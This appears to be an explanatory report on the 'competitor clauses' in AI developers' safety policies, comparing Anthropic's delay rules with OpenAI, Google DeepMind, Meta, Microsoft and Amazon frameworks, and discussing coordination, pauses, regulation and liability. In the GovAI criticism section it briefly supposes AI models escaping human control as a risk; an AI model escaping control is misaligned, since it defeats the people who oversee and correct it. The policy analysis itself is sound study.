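The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then do at least as well, and delay if it can't yet.

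| Situation | Must Anthropic delay if it can't show that the risk is contained? |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close, and all have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No |
| Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in | No |

Under the third clause, Anthropic should make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it would cost no more, but the clause does not necessarily require a delay. Since April, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in situations the clauses don't cover.

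The first clause makes sense because it requires a delay when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when a delay would postpone the threshold. It also limits how much the company loses. Suppose Anthropic leads by eight months and regards three months as a significant lead. If its rivals keep up their usual pace, it has to wait at most five months. If they manage only half that pace with nobody to follow, it could have to wait ten.

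The weakness is in the last two rows of the table. The clauses bind Anthropic only if it has evidence, and it is hard to get evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model when companies test models in secret. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information and have to rely on its best judgement. The policy also leaves "soon" and "significant" undefined, so a four-month lead could be read as requiring a delay or not.

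### Other companies' clauses

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these compared the company's models with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Most of the comparisons concern how strong a company's safeguards must be, so they apply after the company has built a model. The table gives the frameworks' wording at that time.

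| Company | Comparison | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer's system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophe scenario would happen without this particular model | Whether the model meets the critical threshold at all |
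| Microsoft | Tools already available, including open-weight models | How much extra ability counts as a danger |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | How much extra ability counts as a danger |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to lowering its safeguards in response to another developer's actions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to show this.

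Meta's test makes replaceability part of the definition of danger. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the scenario could happen with either model alone, so on a strict reading neither meets the threshold. Each of Parfit's two shooters could make the same defence, since the other's shot alone would have killed the victim. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

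### Two developers a month apart

Suppose company A will reach a dangerous threshold in March, company B in April and company C in September, all working independently. A and B each follow a rule like Anthropic's first clause, and neither has strong safeguards. A doesn't have to wait in March because B will soon have a similar model, and B doesn't have to wait in April because A already has one.

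If only A waited, AI would reach the threshold in April, a month later than if neither company waited. If only B waited, the date would not change. If both waited until C reached the threshold, the delay would be six months. Five of those months depend on A and B both waiting, so a rule based only on each company's own lead would not count them.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would help if both companies adopted it and could see each other's safeguards accurately, because neither could then go below the other. But companies often can't see a rival's safeguards accurately, and may underrate those kept confidential. Suppose A and B both start with safeguards of 10 on some scale, each underestimates the other's by one point, and they take turns lowering their own to a tenth of a point above their estimate. A drops to 9.1, B drops to 8.2, and the tenth move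 brings the level to 1, even though the company lowering its safeguards believes at every step that it is still the more careful one.

### Anthropic's position in November 2026

Anthropic based its announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research partly on expectations about future models, so it is unclear whether the company already had, or would soon have, a highly capable model as the leader's clause defines it. If models that meet the threshold are imminent, the clause's first condition is satisfied.

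Anthropic probably doesn't meet the second condition, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Amodei himself estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that competitors would soon catch up. OpenAI's pretraining loss is also falling quickly. Anthropic could meet the condition only if "soon" meant within a few weeks, or if it had evidence of a much larger lead in automated research than in general ability. The unpublished parts of METR's assessment might include relevant evidence.

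The clause about careful competitors is no easier to trigger. It requires strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will, and the companies have published too little about their safeguards to provide that evidence. If these readings are right, neither clause required Anthropic to delay anything in November. Outside experts must still review the company's risk reports once it passes the threshold, whatever its rivals do.

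Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next training run, and Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The competitor clauses are therefore a poor predictor of how much Anthropic will hold back. The postponement doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would pause for long on its own because of a policy like this, since six weeks is short and the policy didn't require the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that the delay should nudge them towards a larger halt.

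Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since February, so the clauses may change again before anyone has to apply them in a clear case.

### GovAI's criticism

Companies justify weaker safeguards by saying that a dangerous model is already available, so another one adds little risk. Williams and colleagues reply that total risk stays the same only under conditions that often don't hold. For example, if a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, a second model adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. But the terrorist may know only the more famous model, or may combine two models that are good at different things.

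Other risks grow with the number of models or users. If chatbots sometimes give harmful medical advice, a second careless company exposes more people to it. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. A developer a month behind its rival has almost no effect on when the threshold is reached, but it contributes about half of this kind of risk.

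Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode. One company might abandon its safeguards, and the others might quickly lower theirs to stay competitive. Or each company might make a small change that looks harmless by itself. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, it would rise by 34% overall. They contrast this with other industries, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

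The brief appeared before Anthropic replaced its old clause and is mainly about lowering safeguards, but its point about loss of control also applies to the new clauses. If B trains a dangerous model in April because A already has one, two models could escape.

Karnofsky agrees that companies know little about their competitors' safeguards, or even about the abilities of models that competitors use internally. Williams and colleagues see this ignorance as a reason not to relax, but Karnofsky thinks it argues against promising a pause, because a company might then have to make a very large sacrifice that nobody thinks is useful. He regards the competitor clauses mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with fairly small benefits and drawbacks, and says that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

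The main dispute is therefore over what should happen when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Karnofsky's answer is more persuasive for a distant threshold, where a rigid promise made years ahead could turn out badly. It is weaker once a company has announced that it has met the threshold, because the company can then describe the danger and the delay in specific terms.

### Conditional agreements and law

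Conversely, a company can promise to stop if its rivals stop. In the example, A could offer to wait as long as B does. A loses nothing if B refuses. If B accepts, they can delay the threshold by up to six months before C arrives. thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. Amodei has rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he did not distinguish a pause by everyone from one by Anthropic or the United States alone.

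In June 2026 Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others had stopped. According to Quartz (2026), the company warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Outside evaluators working inside each company could do some of the checking. The law may also limit what companies in the same country can agree with one another, and Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

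The length of any delay depends on how far behind the nearest capable developer outside the agreement is. On Amodei's estimates, one American company acting alone could delay a threshold by a few months at most before an independent rival reached it. If all the leading American companies stopped together, Chinese developers would need another six to 12 months at the usual pace, and longer if they depend on American models and ideas. Adding the nearest company outside an agreement therefore extends the delay the most, even if that company contributes little to progress.

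A law could bind companies that would never act voluntarily. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must set the rules instead of "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block commercial releases and internal training when the risk was unacceptable, according to Mathur. Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting the computing power companies use for AI research but, according to Johnson, prefers pauses that end when the safeguards are ready, because they reward companies for building safer models. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

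Williams and colleagues use an asbestos case to show how several parties can be liable for a harm when no single one made the difference. A worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Courts in some countries would hold each mine liable. If courts treated AI developers the same way, A and B could both have to pay for a disaster that either model would have caused, and neither could avoid liability by showing that the other was only a month away.
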